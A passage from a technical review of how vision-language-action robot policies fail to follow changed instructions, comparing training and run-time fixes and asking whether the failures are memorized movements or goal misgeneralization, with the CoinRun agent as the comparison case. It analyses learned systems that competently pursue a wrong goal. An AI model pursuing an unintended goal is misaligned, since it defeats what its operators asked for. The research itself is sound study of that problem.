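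When the demonstrations used one layout, the policy had to use the sentence to choose among four objects, and it made no errors. But it nearly always failed when the objects moved, as a policy would if it had learned a place for each name, so several requests per scene are not enough on their own. With four layouts, the demonstrations covered both directions of the table, and the policy succeeded in most new arrangements.

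The experiment doesn't show that mirrored layouts are especially useful. Four other layouts might have worked just as well, since any of them would have made the arm reach to different places for the same object.

In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) covered far more combinations in simulation. They randomly moved and rotated the objects and furniture, transferred tasks to other LIBERO environments, paraphrased the instructions, and kept 132,610 successful trajectories for training. Their policy completed 52% of LIBERO-PRO's changed requests, compared with 26% for π0.5. It also completed 94% of Object tasks with swapped positions and 86.5% of Object episodes with the target moved by 28 cm.

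Much of this may be due to the policy's design. A separate detector gives it a list of the objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to learn to find them from the movements alone. When Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions in that list but left the camera images unchanged, success on Object fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. They also started from demonstrations of all 130 LIBERO tasks, while the usual π0.5 policy trains on 40. The result shows that a small policy can do well on these tests, but not how much the data contributed.

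### More demonstrations and more practice

More demonstrations of the same kind didn't close the gap when Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on larger shares of the LIBERO data. When they went from a quarter of the demonstrations to all of them, with the same number of updates, success with swapped positions barely changed on Spatial, Goal and Long, and fell from 39.6% to 23.8% on Object. On the real arm, quadrupling the demonstrations in the single layout raised successes in the two new-position tests only from 1 to 3 out of 50. These comparisons cover only a fourfold range, so they don't rule out an effect from much larger collections.

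Reinforcement learning lets a policy try movements that no one demonstrated. Chen and colleagues trained three policies further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and rewarded them for completing the original tasks in the original scenes. Success during training rose from about 80% to 88%, but the standard policy's scores on swapped positions and changed requests stayed within four points of their earlier values. After the same training, the policy trained with the full ECT method still completed 68.4% of the swapped Object tasks, compared with 22.4% for the standard policy.

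This is unsurprising, because a policy that goes to a remembered place earns the full reward as long as the object is always there. The outcome depends on which tasks the reward covers. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded π0.5 for completing LIBERO-PRO's changed requests and found that it improved. They also used a vision-language model to relabel failed attempts as successes at what the robot had actually done. For example, if the robot was asked for a green container but put tape in the bowl, the attempt counted as a success at putting the tape in the bowl. With this relabelling, the policy needed about a fifth as many attempts to reach the same performance. On a real Franka arm, success on a new task rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% without relabelling. The policies were tested on requests they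 had practised, so the gains show that reinforcement learning can teach new requests, but they don't show that it teaches a policy to handle requests it hasn't practised.

### Which explanation gains from these experiments

Glossop and colleagues kept the network and the camera images the same and changed only the sentences and movements paired with those images, and the policy followed instructions better. This is evidence against the idea that VLAs ignore language because of their architecture.

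These results support the retrieval view as an account of what a policy learns when the sentence alone is enough to choose a movement. The view explains how the single-layout UR5e policy could distinguish four objects perfectly and still fail to find them when they were moved, and it correctly predicts that more demonstrations in the same layout would not help. But such policies don't seem to be limited to retrieval, since the same kind of policy found most of the moved objects after training on four layouts.

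These results support the data view most, because the improvements were selective. New layouts in the training data helped π0.5 find objects that had moved, but helped much less when the request changed. On Spatial, they reduced errors with destinations but not with object names. A general improvement in robustness would not produce that pattern. The data view does not yet explain why π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 differ after training on similar data, or the effect of freezing the language model.

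A fuller test would train four copies of one policy on the same number of demonstrations: one scene with one request, one scene with several requests, several scenes with the same request, and several scenes with every request in each. The UR5e study covers the two conditions with several requests. The two with only one request would show how well a policy can do without needing the sentence, and whether learning to find one object in many places makes it easier to learn the names of others.

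## Training objectives and run-time corrections that strengthen language

Lian and colleagues recommend recording more scenes in which several tasks are possible, but note that much existing robot data has one obvious task per scene and would be expensive to replace. Several groups have therefore kept the demonstrations and changed either how a policy learns from them or how it chooses movements at run time.

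### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

If a policy uses the sentence, its movement should make the sentence easier to guess. Someone who sees a robot pick up the butter can infer the request better than someone who sees only the table. LangForce, the method that Lian and colleagues propose, turns this idea into a log-likelihood ratio:

log [π(a | o, l) / p(a | o)] = log p(l | a, o) − log p(l | o).

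The ratio is zero when the policy would have been just as likely to make the movement without the sentence. The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule.

To train both a vision-only prior p(a | o) and a language-conditioned posterior π(a | o, l) in one network, LangForce adds 64 trainable "query" tokens. The action generator receives only the internal states of these queries. Each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the order of the input determines what the queries contain. In one pass they come between the image and the sentence and can carry only visual information, H_prior. In the other they come last and can draw on both, H_post. Training minimizes

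0.7 · L_flow(H_post) + 0.3 · L_flow(H_prior) − 0.1 · L_LLR,

where L_flow is the usual flow-matching loss and

L_LLR = log p(l | o, H_prior) − sg[log p(l | o)].

The symbol sg means that training treats the term as a constant. At run time the robot needs only the second pass, so LangForce doesn't slow it down.

The practical loss differs from the ratio that motivates it. The network computes H_prior from the image alone, so H_prior can't contain any information about the instruction that the image lacks. Increasing log p(l | o, H_prior) therefore trains the network to guess the instruction from the scene, and the scene shortcut arises because scenes predict instructions. The term may still help by giving the network practice with language. Lian and colleagues give an example in which LangForce solves a written maths problem and their baseline responds with gibberish.

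On SimplerEnv, LangForce raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% over 480 trials per task, a gain of 11.3 percentage points. (The paper's introduction reports a gain of 8.8 points and its ablation text gives a final score of 63.5%, but the four task scores average 66.5%.) With the query tokens alone, average success was 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the training objective. More than half of the gain came from one task, putting an eggplant in a basket.

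It is harder to tell whether the policy follows language better, because each SimplerEnv scene has its own task. On RoboCasa, LangForce scored 4.8 points higher than the baseline. Language had added only about three points to the baseline's score, so some of LangForce's gain probably came from better handling of objects. A test on a real arm is more relevant, because the demonstrations showed four vegetables being picked up in the same scene. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the baseline in 71, but the counts don't separate wrong choices from failed grasps.

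Lian and colleagues also measured how well each model could predict the Goal instructions from the image. The average error was 8.5 nats per token for the baseline and 9.5 for LangForce, and they interpret the higher error as LangForce preserving its uncertainty about the task. But a model that knew the ten equally common instructions, and was unsure only which one applied, would have an error of about 2.3 nats (ln 10) for the whole sentence. Errors this large mean that both models were poor at predicting the sentences at all, so they are weak evidence about uncertainty between tasks.

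### Proposing movements before reading the request

Xu and colleagues start from the same rule in BayesVLA, but train the two parts one after the other:

π(a | o, l) ∝ π_p(a | o) · L(l | o, a).

The prior π_p is trained without language to learn which movements are possible. A second stage trains the likelihood L to identify which of them fit the instruction. For grasping, the prior can be an existing model such as AnyGrasp, which proposes many ways to grip the objects on the table, and the second stage scores these proposals using text and image features. For the movement after contact, Xu and colleagues train their own diffusion model and add language features later. Lian and colleagues note that the visual part has to stay frozen in the second stage, whereas LangForce trains everything together.

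The separation protects the visual skills from being overwritten, but it makes the choice of prior important. If the robot always moves the soup in the prior's training demonstrations, the prior may favour the soup so strongly that the likelihood cannot outweigh it. If the prior never proposes the butter, the likelihood cannot make the robot choose it. AnyGrasp largely avoids this problem because it was trained on grasps of many kinds of object. The model for the later movement does not avoid it if its own training data always pair an object with one destination.

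### Getting words into the network and keeping their meaning

OpenVLA-OFT's developers, Kim, Finn and Liang, changed the architecture for their two-armed robot. They added feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), which averages the instruction's word embeddings into one vector and computes from it a scale γ and a shift β for every channel of the visual features F:

F′ = (1 + γ) · F + β.

The sentence thus alters the image features throughout the vision encoder, much as the sentence vector did in CLIPort. On two tasks with three possible targets each, the policy without FiLM chose the requested one about a third of the time, no better than guessing. This is evidence against a simple version of the data view, because the demonstrations for these tasks did require language. The policy may have ignored the sentence because it mattered in only a few frames of each demonstration. The LIBERO version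 of OpenVLA-OFT, which does very badly on changed requests, doesn't use FiLM.

Physical Intelligence's knowledge insulation addresses a different problem, the damage that action training does to the language model. It stops the action expert's errors from changing the rest of the network. With θ for the weights of the vision-language backbone and φ for those of the action expert, the loss has the form

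L_tokens(θ) + L_flow(φ, sg[h_θ(o, l)]),

where h_θ is what the backbone passes to the expert. The backbone still learns about movement, because it practises predicting movements as tokens alongside web data. But the expert, which starts out knowing nothing, can no longer push noisy corrections into it.

Preserving a model's pretrained knowledge doesn't guarantee that the robot's actions will reflect it. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) reimplemented knowledge insulation with web data on VLA-Adapter. It scored 0% on LIBERO-PRO's swapped positions, against 2.3% for ordinary training. Freezing the backbone, which preserves all of its pretrained knowledge, also scored 0%. The paper proposes a rival method and tests a small model without Physical Intelligence's broad robot training, so its comparison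 is weak evidence of how insulation affects π0.5.

Anchor-Align lets the action loss change the backbone but penalizes every layer for drifting from a frozen copy. It also trains the backbone to name the direction of the next movement, such as "left" or "up", from the same camera image. The swap score rose to 22.6%.

Dalal and colleagues also tested a larger policy on a real arm with a changed request. The instructions in the demonstrations named only a green mug. When the instruction named a pink mug in a scene with both, the ordinarily trained policy still took the green one in 90% of 20 trials. With Anchor-Align, the robot picked up the pink mug every time but placed it correctly in only 40% of trials. In a separate test with rearranged objects, it completed the green-mug task in 60% of trials, so it wasn't simply choosing pink regardless of the instruction. One colour word is a narrow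 test, but the result shows that a policy can respond to a word it never needed in its robot demonstrations, if training preserves the word's meaning.

### Amplifying the difference the words make

Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), from *When Vision Overrides Language*, works on a policy that has already been trained. It adapts classifier-free guidance from image generation, where a model predicts an image once with the caption and once without, then exaggerates the difference. For a robot, with a(no words) and a(words) as the two predicted movements, the rule is

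a = a(no words) + ω · (a(words) − a(no words)).

With ω = 1 this is the original policy, and a larger ω gives the words more weight. Suppose the soup is on the left and the butter on the right. Without an instruction, the policy would move the arm 4 cm left. When told to fetch the butter, it moves the arm 1 cm left, so the words have shifted the movement 3 cm to the right, but the arm still moves towards the soup. With ω = 1.5 the movement is −4 + 1.5 × 3 = 0.5, so the arm moves half a centimetre right, towards the butter.

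The same rule applied to log-probabilities gives

log P_CAG(a) = log P(a | o) + ω · [log P(a | o, l) − log P(a | o)] + constant.

By Bayes' rule, the bracket equals log P(l | a, o) apart from a constant, so

P_CAG(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o)^ω.

Guidance therefore raises the influence of the sentence to a power and leaves the scene's influence unchanged. For policies that output movements as numbers, this is exact only in special cases, such as two normal distributions with the same spread. In other cases, the combined movement may be unlikely under both predictions. The study found that too large an ω made the arm clumsy, and it used an ω of 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

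The prediction without words can come from the same policy with a blank instruction, which requires no further training, or from a second model trained without language. These are the averages on LIBERO-CF.

| Policy | Version | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | original | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | CAG, no training | 5.8% | 0.9% | 76.3% |
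| OpenVLA-OFT | CAG, second model | 11.3% | 2.1% | 41.0% |
| π0 | original | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0 | CAG, no training | 31.9% | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| π0 | CAG, second model | 37.3% | 10.4% | 25.8% |
| π0.5 | original | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0.5 | CAG, no training | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| π0.5 | CAG, second model | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

CAG stopped the robot from doing the old task far more often than it got the robot to do the new one. When CAG used the second model, OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task 38 percentage points less often but the requested task less than two points more often, so most of the drop came from trials in which the robot completed neither. π0.5 gained more, as one would expect if instructions already shifted its actions toward the requested task.

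Developers usually prepare image generators for guidance by leaving out some captions during training. But when the researchers fine-tuned π0.5 with instructions randomly removed and then applied guidance, it touched the requested object in only 9.5% of episodes on one LIBERO-CF suite, compared with 39.3% without any correction.

In tests on a real arm, π0.5 received 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and at most one of each alternative. CAG with a second model raised average success by 17.2 points. The gain was largest, 36.7 points, where the requests named different destinations for the same cup.

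### What success on "do something" measures

In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same subtraction and call it Residual Affordance Steering. Their full method, Residual Semantic Steering, adds training on paraphrases written by a language model. They describe the prediction made without words as the robot's visual instinct and aim to suppress movements that come only from it.

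Zhan and colleagues test the policies under nine conditions, including the original instructions, paraphrases, shuffled words, and sentences with up to 80% of the words masked. Two of the conditions, a blank instruction and the phrase "Do something", contain no information about the task. In both, an episode counts as a success if the robot completes the scene's original task, and the result goes into the average that they present as robustness. *When Vision Overrides Language* instead treats success with a blank instruction as a symptom of the scene shortcut.

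The choice has a large effect on the reported gain. Steering alone raised π0.5's average from 75.9% to 84.4%. Of those 8.5 points, 4.7 came from the blank and "do something" conditions, 3.4 from the masked sentences, and only 0.4 from the original, paraphrased and shuffled instructions together.

| Suite | "Do something", original π0.5 | "Do something", with steering | Real instruction, with steering |
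|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 47.8% | 86.6% | 97.8% |
| Object | 56.2% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Goal | 10.8% | 9.2% | 96.6% |
| Long | 72.8% | 81.4% | 92.8% |

Given "do something" instead of the real instruction, the steered policy did just as well on Object but could only guess the task on Goal. These scores therefore measure how well the policy infers the usual task from the scene.

In discussing their paper's limitations, Zhan and colleagues warn that a steered robot may hesitate when told to "do something", and present this as a safeguard against acting on habit. But their figures show the robot carrying out the habitual task much more often than before steering.

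With blank instructions, π0.5's improvement over the original policy probably came from the retraining that accompanied steering, perhaps because that retraining included practice without instructions. Steering itself is unlikely to be the cause, because the two predictions are identical when the instruction is blank, so the formula leaves the movement unchanged. The blank-instruction score stayed between 68.8% and 70.5% whether the steering strength was 1.05 or 3.

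A policy can have a strong default behavior when the instruction is uninformative and still follow specific instructions. The policy scored 96.6% on Goal, so its high score on "do something" doesn't prove that it ignores real instructions. That high score doesn't demonstrate robustness to language either, because "do something" doesn't specify the task that counts as correct.

Zhan and colleagues came closer to testing new requests by withholding two Goal tasks whose objects appeared in the other tasks. After ten training steps on the withheld tasks, π0.5 completed 27% of episodes without steering and 17% with it. After 1,000 steps, it completed 91% without steering and 98% with it. Averaged over the three training lengths, steering alone scored slightly below the original method, and paraphrase training alone scored six percentage points above it.

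### Making impossible requests fail

ICBench uses the opposite scoring rule and counts it as a failure when a policy completes the original task after a contradictory instruction. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose Instruction-Guided Attention Recalibration, which identifies "sink" tokens by unusually large values in the network's internal states. These tokens attract a lot of attention without carrying much meaning. In selected parts of the network, the method multiplies the attention to sink tokens in the text by 0.6 and gives the attention it removed to the other text tokens.

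The published formula only moves attention from the sinks in the text to the other words, although the paper presents the method as restoring a balance between vision and language. If the sinks receive 10% of the attention and the other words 5%, the new shares are 6% and 9%, so the text as a whole still gets 15%. For π0, the paper uses a different, contrastive version.

On Goal, π0 completed the original task after 36–46% of contradictory requests, down from 76–90%. OpenVLA-OFT did so after 58–70%, down from 90–98%. π0.5 changed little and did the original task slightly more often under one kind of contradiction. Average success with normal instructions changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, so the method hadn't made the policies generally worse.

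In the real-arm demonstration, π0 with the correction hovered or closed its gripper on nothing when the request was impossible. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as detecting the contradiction, but the policy could equally be reacting more strongly to unfamiliar wording. Testing the correction on possible requests with equally unfamiliar words would help distinguish these explanations, because a policy that detects contradictions should still carry out those requests. When a request changes, the policy must also carry out the new task as well as stop the old movement.

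### When amplification strengthens the wrong effect

CAG assumes that the instruction steers the arm correctly. But the other Zhang and colleagues found that in π0.5, the instruction's influence through the image tends to steer the arm towards the named object's current position, while its direct influence on movement often steers the arm towards where the object was in training.

Suppose positive numbers represent a preference for the soup's current position and negative numbers a preference for its old position. Without an instruction, the arm's preference is 0. The instruction adds 1 through the image route and subtracts 3 through the direct route, for a total of −2. CAG with ω = 1.5 scales this to −3, so the arm favours the old position more strongly.

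This seems to have happened in practice. After the alphabet soup swapped places with the butter, the original π0.5 reached the soup in 21 of 50 episodes, but only in 5 with CAG. Most of the other grasps landed on the butter, which was now where the soup had been in training. CAG did improve reaching for the orange juice, so the effect of amplifying a whole sentence depends on which of the sentence's influences is stronger for that object.

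Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG) measures the two influences separately. At each step of generating a movement, it compares the network's predicted direction v with the direction it would predict if one route were blocked:

v_g = v − v(main-camera image cannot read object names),

v_d = v − v(action tokens cannot read the instruction).

It then replaces v with

v + 5 · v_g − v_d.

In the example, this is −2 + 5 × 1 − (−3) = 6, which points towards the soup. PSG needs no training and no information about where the object is, but each step takes two extra passes through the action expert. The researchers chose the factor of 5 on development episodes that are also part of the final test, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

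In Object scenes with swapped positions, PSG raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 first grasped the requested object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and success from 16.6% to 40.8%. CAG raised the first-grasp share to 26.6% and left success almost unchanged at 16.4%. The original policy reached the moved milk carton in none of 50 episodes, compared with 46 with PSG. PSG also reduced success in ordinary LIBERO episodes less than CAG did, from 96.7% to 95.2%, compared with 87.7% for CAG.

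### Changed requests compared

Zhang and colleagues tested these corrections on both moved objects and changed requests, so their figures are the best available for comparison. The LIBERO-PRO columns average the Spatial, Object and Goal suites. The LIBERO-CF column leaves out the multi-step tasks.

| π0.5 with | Moved objects: success | Changed requests, LIBERO-PRO: reached | Changed requests, LIBERO-PRO: success | Changed requests, LIBERO-CF: success |
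|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.7% | 44.6% | 29.6% | 12.3% |
| CAG, no training | 29.6% | 47.7% | 32.1% | 17.9% |
| CAG, second model | not tested | not tested | not tested | 19.0% |
| PSG | 44.7% | 50.4% | 34.3% | 18.2% |
| Residual Semantic Steering | 46.1% | 58.8% | 37.1% | not tested |

PSG gained 13 points on moved objects but only about five on LIBERO-PRO's changed requests, so an average over both would exaggerate how much better the policy follows a new instruction. CAG's gain of 2.5 points on changed requests may be chance. Residual Semantic Steering did best on changed requests, even though its developers' robustness average also counts acting without a request as a success. It also required retraining, so part of its improvement may come from the paraphrases used in training.

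Whether CAG or PSG works better depends on the scene. On LIBERO-CF's Spatial tasks, CAG reached the requested object in 41.9% of episodes and PSG in 38.8%. On its Object tasks, PSG reached it in 28.4%, CAG in 13.6% and the original policy in 7.4%. One would expect separating the routes to help most on the Object tasks, because names in that suite are closely tied to training places. Even there, π0.5 with PSG completed only 12.8% of the requested tasks.

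## Whether this is goal misgeneralization or memorization

π0.5 never reached a milk carton that had been moved, but it usually did with Zhang and colleagues' Pathway-Separated Guidance. The guidance involves no training, so π0.5 must already have been able to find the carton. Without the guidance, it failed because the arm went somewhere else. AI safety researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Robotics researchers more often describe such failures as memorized movements.

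The difference has practical consequences. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that when a system has the wrong goal, work that usually improves generalization can be useless or harmful, because the system then pursues that goal more competently. For example, better grasping would help an arm that goes to the butter and drops it, but it would make an arm that fetches the soup instead of the butter deliver the soup more often.

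### Two definitions and the CoinRun agent

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, still dodging enemies.

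On their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R),

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d).

p_agent averages over possible rewards R that an agent might be pursuing, and p_device averages over "devices" d, fixed rules for responding to each observation. The weights η give the prior plausibility of each reward or device. When reward is low, the policy is pursuing the wrong goal if p_agent is larger than p_device on average, and has stopped working if p_device is larger.

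*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term without requiring a reward. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it amounts to doing some task well, whether or not the model represents that goal internally. A model is capable of a task if it needs little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task but doesn't do it, and its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. Shah and colleagues require capability, which Langosco and colleagues do not, so that failures caused by a lack of ability aren't attributed to the goal.

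Both accounts share three conditions: the agent stays competent when conditions differ from training, its behaviour fits another goal, and that goal led to the same behaviour as the intended one during training. The CoinRun agent meets all three, since it gets through levels it has never seen, it heads for the right-hand end, and the coin was always at that end in training. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin made invisible, the agent earned nearly the same reward, so it had apparently been touching misplaced coins only by accident.

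### Policies that never had a reward

Most robot policies in these tests learned by behaviour cloning, which uses no reward. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for agents trained to maximize a reward, so their definition, read strictly, doesn't cover these policies. They chose reinforcement learning because it separates the reward from knowledge of how the environment works. They consider capability and goal hard to separate in supervised learning, which includes behaviour cloning.

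Shah and colleagues' definition covers any system that learns by scoring well on training data. A cloned policy is scored on how closely it matches the demonstrations, so the intended goal in a new scene is presumably to do what a demonstrator would have done there given the same instruction. But the definition is very broad. Shah and colleagues suggest that even an image classifier that detects snow instead of wolves has a misgeneralized goal.

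The missing reward probably matters less than it seems. LIBERO's simulator checks whether the robot has completed the requested task. That check could serve as the reward in Langosco and colleagues' comparison, which uses the policy's paths, not its training history. Chen and colleagues also trained π0.5 further with a reward, and the standard policy kept failing at nearly the same rate. It would be odd to say that the policy had memorized its movements before that training and had the wrong goal afterwards.

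No published study seems to have applied the term "goal misgeneralization" to language-conditioned robot arms. Recent work on it still concerns reinforcement learning. For example, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents from more than 100 training pipelines. Roboticists make a similar distinction in other terms. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026), a study of SmolVLA and π0.5, warns that a high success rate can conflate manipulation skill with choosing the instructed target. Chen and colleagues don't discuss goal misgeneralization, but they are careful to call trials only "retrieval-like", and the same caution would apply to attributing the failures to goals.

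### Evidence that the arm pursues a wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning agents, scores each agent on the suspected wrong goal as well as the intended one, because an incompetent agent would do badly on both. LIBERO-CF similarly counts how often a policy completes the old task, and OpenVLA-OFT did so far more often than it completed the requested one.

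π0.5 can also adjust its movements to suit the wrong object. In Chen and colleagues' trials, the arm followed a wrong item even after they had shifted it. And when the instruction was gibberish, both OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 tended to carry out one complete task instead of waving the arm about.

*LTM* (2026), which adds a memory to π0.5, reports what may be the most goal-like behaviour. A real robot was asked to take between one and four objects out of a box. The ordinary π0.5 moved the right number in only 11.25% of trials. It tended to keep picking until the number of objects left in the box was about the average left in the demonstrations. So the number it moved seems to have depended on how many it took to reach a familiar end state.

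A simpler explanation is that the ordinary π0.5 has no record of how many objects it has moved. Unless the box always starts with the same number of objects, it can't determine from the current image when to stop. On Shah and colleagues' definition, this would be a lack of ability. Consistent with this, the version with memory succeeded in 82.5% of trials. A rule such as "pick if the box looks too full" would also produce the observed behaviour without anything one would normally call a goal.

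### Evidence that it repeats a memorized movement

In an episode illustrated by Zhou and colleagues, the salad dressing was missing and the robot closed its gripper on empty air, which a robot trying to fetch the dressing should not do. Mixtures of trained movements are also hard to describe as goals. In one of the few that Chen and colleagues recorded, π0.5 carried out a whole segment of one trained task and then began a segment of another, although the instruction asked for a different combination of two objects. We can assign a goal to each segment, but it is hard to name one for the whole episode.

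The paths in the demonstrations also seem to limit where the arm can go next. Chen, Tian and colleagues changed instructions halfway through LIBERO tasks and observed that the arm tends to be easier to redirect when the gripper paths of the two tasks overlap, as they do for putting a bowl on the plate and putting it on the stove. A policy that pursued a goal should depend less on whether a demonstration leads there from the arm's current position.

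*Affordance Field Intervention* (2025) calls such failures "memory traps". Its system detects them, moves the gripper back to a safer recent position, and searches for a new route using a map that scores each position in space. The policy proposes movements during this search, but the map determines the overall direction. This remedy makes sense if the policy can't find a new route itself, but a policy that needs this help could still have a goal.

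Low success after a change is weaker evidence. In *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints*, Grant, Rothenberg and colleagues (2026) report that MolmoAct2, a VLA that scores 97.2% on LIBERO, averages 18.6% on LIBERO-PRO tasks with changed positions or requests. They take this as a sign that the model has memorized poses. But the CoinRun agent's reward also fell sharply when the coin moved, so a low score is compatible with either goal misgeneralization or memorization.

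Returning to an object's old place doesn't prove memorization either, even though most of the policies that Zhang and colleagues tested did so almost every time. The CoinRun agent also goes to where its target used to be, but it looks goal-directed because it gets there through unfamiliar levels with new arrangements of obstacles. The robot arms mostly faced tables on which the recorded path to the old place was still open, so they didn't need to find another way.

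The comparison with CoinRun is weakest on this question. Langosco and colleagues regard varied training as a prerequisite for goal misgeneralization, because without it reinforcement learning agents tend to memorize simple sequences of actions. They trained their agents on 100,000 generated levels. The usual LIBERO policy trains on 40 tasks with the objects in nearly fixed places, so we should expect it to memorize a good deal. Broadly trained policies such as the original π0.5 may be closer to the CoinRun agent, but their developers have mostly tested whether they do the right thing rather than how they behave when they fail.

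### Whether the word "goal" adds anything

One might object that goal misgeneralization and memorization both claim too much, or that the two descriptions are compatible. Suppose π0.5 uses the instruction to look up a trained movement and the camera to correct the last few centimetres. We would then already expect it to deliver the wrong object smoothly and to follow that object when it shifts by 10 cm. Adding that its goal is to fetch whatever stands in the soup's usual place predicts nothing more about those trials.

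Shah and colleagues' definition can't settle whether a policy has a misgeneralized goal or is a memorized lookup. A lookup can also do a task well, so the same policy could be both under their definition. Langosco and colleagues' comparison does treat the two as competing explanations, and a simplified calculation shows what evidence would favour a goal.

Suppose a device is equally likely to move in any of four directions in each unfamiliar situation, and only one direction leads to the old target. The probability that it moves toward the target in all n such situations is (1/4)ⁿ. Now suppose an agent is equally likely to have any of ten goals, one of which is to reach the old target. There is a 1 in 10 chance that it has that goal, and if it does, it moves toward the target every time.

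| Unfamiliar situations | Probability for the device | Probability for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 10% |

Familiar situations don't help distinguish goal misgeneralization from memorization, because the demonstrations have already taught the policy how to move in them. A shift of a few centimetres barely makes a situation unfamiliar, since a neural network responds similarly to similar images. Attributing a goal to the policy helps explain its behaviour only when it keeps reaching the same wrong outcome in ways that no demonstration taught it.

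### Four behaviours judged by the conditions

When OpenVLA-OFT does an Object scene's usual task despite a different request, memorization explains the failure at least as well as a wrong goal does, though this failure may look the most like a wrong goal. The goal "do this scene's task" fits the behaviour and matched the instruction in every Object demonstration, and OpenVLA-OFT does the task competently. But the camera image is the same as in training when only the request changes, so this is little evidence that its competence survives a change. When the object moves, OpenVLA-OFT nearly always misses it, even at distances under 20 cm. Shah and colleagues also require, for goal misgeneralization, that the policy could do the requested task after a little tuning. There is little sign of this, as even the strongest correction tested on LIBERO-CF barely raised its success on the requested tasks.

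π0.5 is a better candidate when it goes to the named object's old place, takes what it finds there and follows it if it shifts. "Fetch whatever stands in the soup's usual place" agreed with "fetch the soup" throughout training. The ability to reach the intended object is often present too, since blocking the direct route from the words to the action tokens more than doubled how often π0.5 reached the moved object, with no retraining. That isn't tuning in Shah and colleagues' sense, but it is good evidence of what tuning is meant to reveal. The main doubt is whether its competence reaches beyond small corrections.

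An arm that closes on nothing at an empty spot doesn't meet the conditions for goal misgeneralization as they stand. It has completed no task, and the only skill it has shown is reaching a familiar spot by a familiar path. There is some case for calling this goal misgeneralization, since "go to this spot" agreed with the intended goal in training and the CoinRun agent's goal was also a place. That case would be much stronger if the arm reached the spot by a new path.

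Doing one default task in response to gibberish does not qualify as goal misgeneralization for another reason. The goal of always turning on the stove would have matched the demonstrations for only one of the ten Goal tasks, so it did not agree with the intended goal in training. One could say that the goal is to turn on the stove when the sentence is unreadable, but no demonstration came with an unreadable sentence, so any other default would fit the training data equally well. Gibberish also doesn't specify a task, so there is no intended task that the policy could be capable of doing.

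The diagnosis can therefore differ between policies, and between objects for the same policy. When an object has moved, π0.5 can often reach it with Pathway-Separated Guidance, but π0 hardly ever can. A lost ability to locate the object explains π0's failure without reference to goals. π0.5 could reach the milk carton but went elsewhere, whereas it doesn't reliably connect the name "BBQ sauce" with the right bottle.

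### Seeing whether the arm finds a new way to the wrong end

The success of more varied training doesn't show whether a policy had learned a wrong goal or memorized a movement. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent, and demonstrations in several layouts greatly improved robot policies. Such data would make both a wrong goal and a single memorized movement less successful in training.

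Langosco and colleagues suggest a better approach with an experiment on a 20-by-20 grid. They wrote programs to generate different kinds of path. One kind starts in a random square and goes directly to the old goal, although the goal has moved. Another wanders at random until it crosses the one path a policy might have memorized, then follows that path to the end. Their formula gave the first kind a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent and the second about 7%. Both kinds can end in the same square, so a test has to examine the route as well as the destination.

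The equivalent robot experiment would start from a scene where the policy reliably reaches for the wrong object. The experimenters would then make the familiar movement fail while keeping that object as the policy's target.

| Change | Memorized movement with small visual corrections | Policy that pursues the wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong object moves 30 cm while the arm is reaching for it | Carries on to the old spot | Turns and follows it |
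| An obstacle blocks the trained path | Runs into the obstacle or stalls | Goes around it |
| The arm starts from an unfamiliar pose | Stalls, wanders, or first finds its way back to the trained path | Takes a new route to the object |

The same changes need a control in which the policy reaches for the right object under an ordinary instruction. If the arm can't get around an obstacle even then, its failure in the main test shows only that it can't avoid obstacles. Even a system that certainly has a target can be expected to fail sometimes. Grant, Rothenberg and colleagues built a planner that stores the name of its target and looks for it again when a step fails. When they moved objects by 10 cm during an episode, the planner completed 60% of trials. An experimenter who required near-perfect scores would wrongly conclude that this planner had no goal.

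A test should also distinguish between possible wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of a CoinRun level permeable to test whether their agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. The agent went through the wall every one of the 114 times it got there, which suggests it was moving right. Experimenters could similarly tell whether a robot's goal is "fetch this item" or "go to this place" by moving the wrong object far enough.

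### How close existing experiments come

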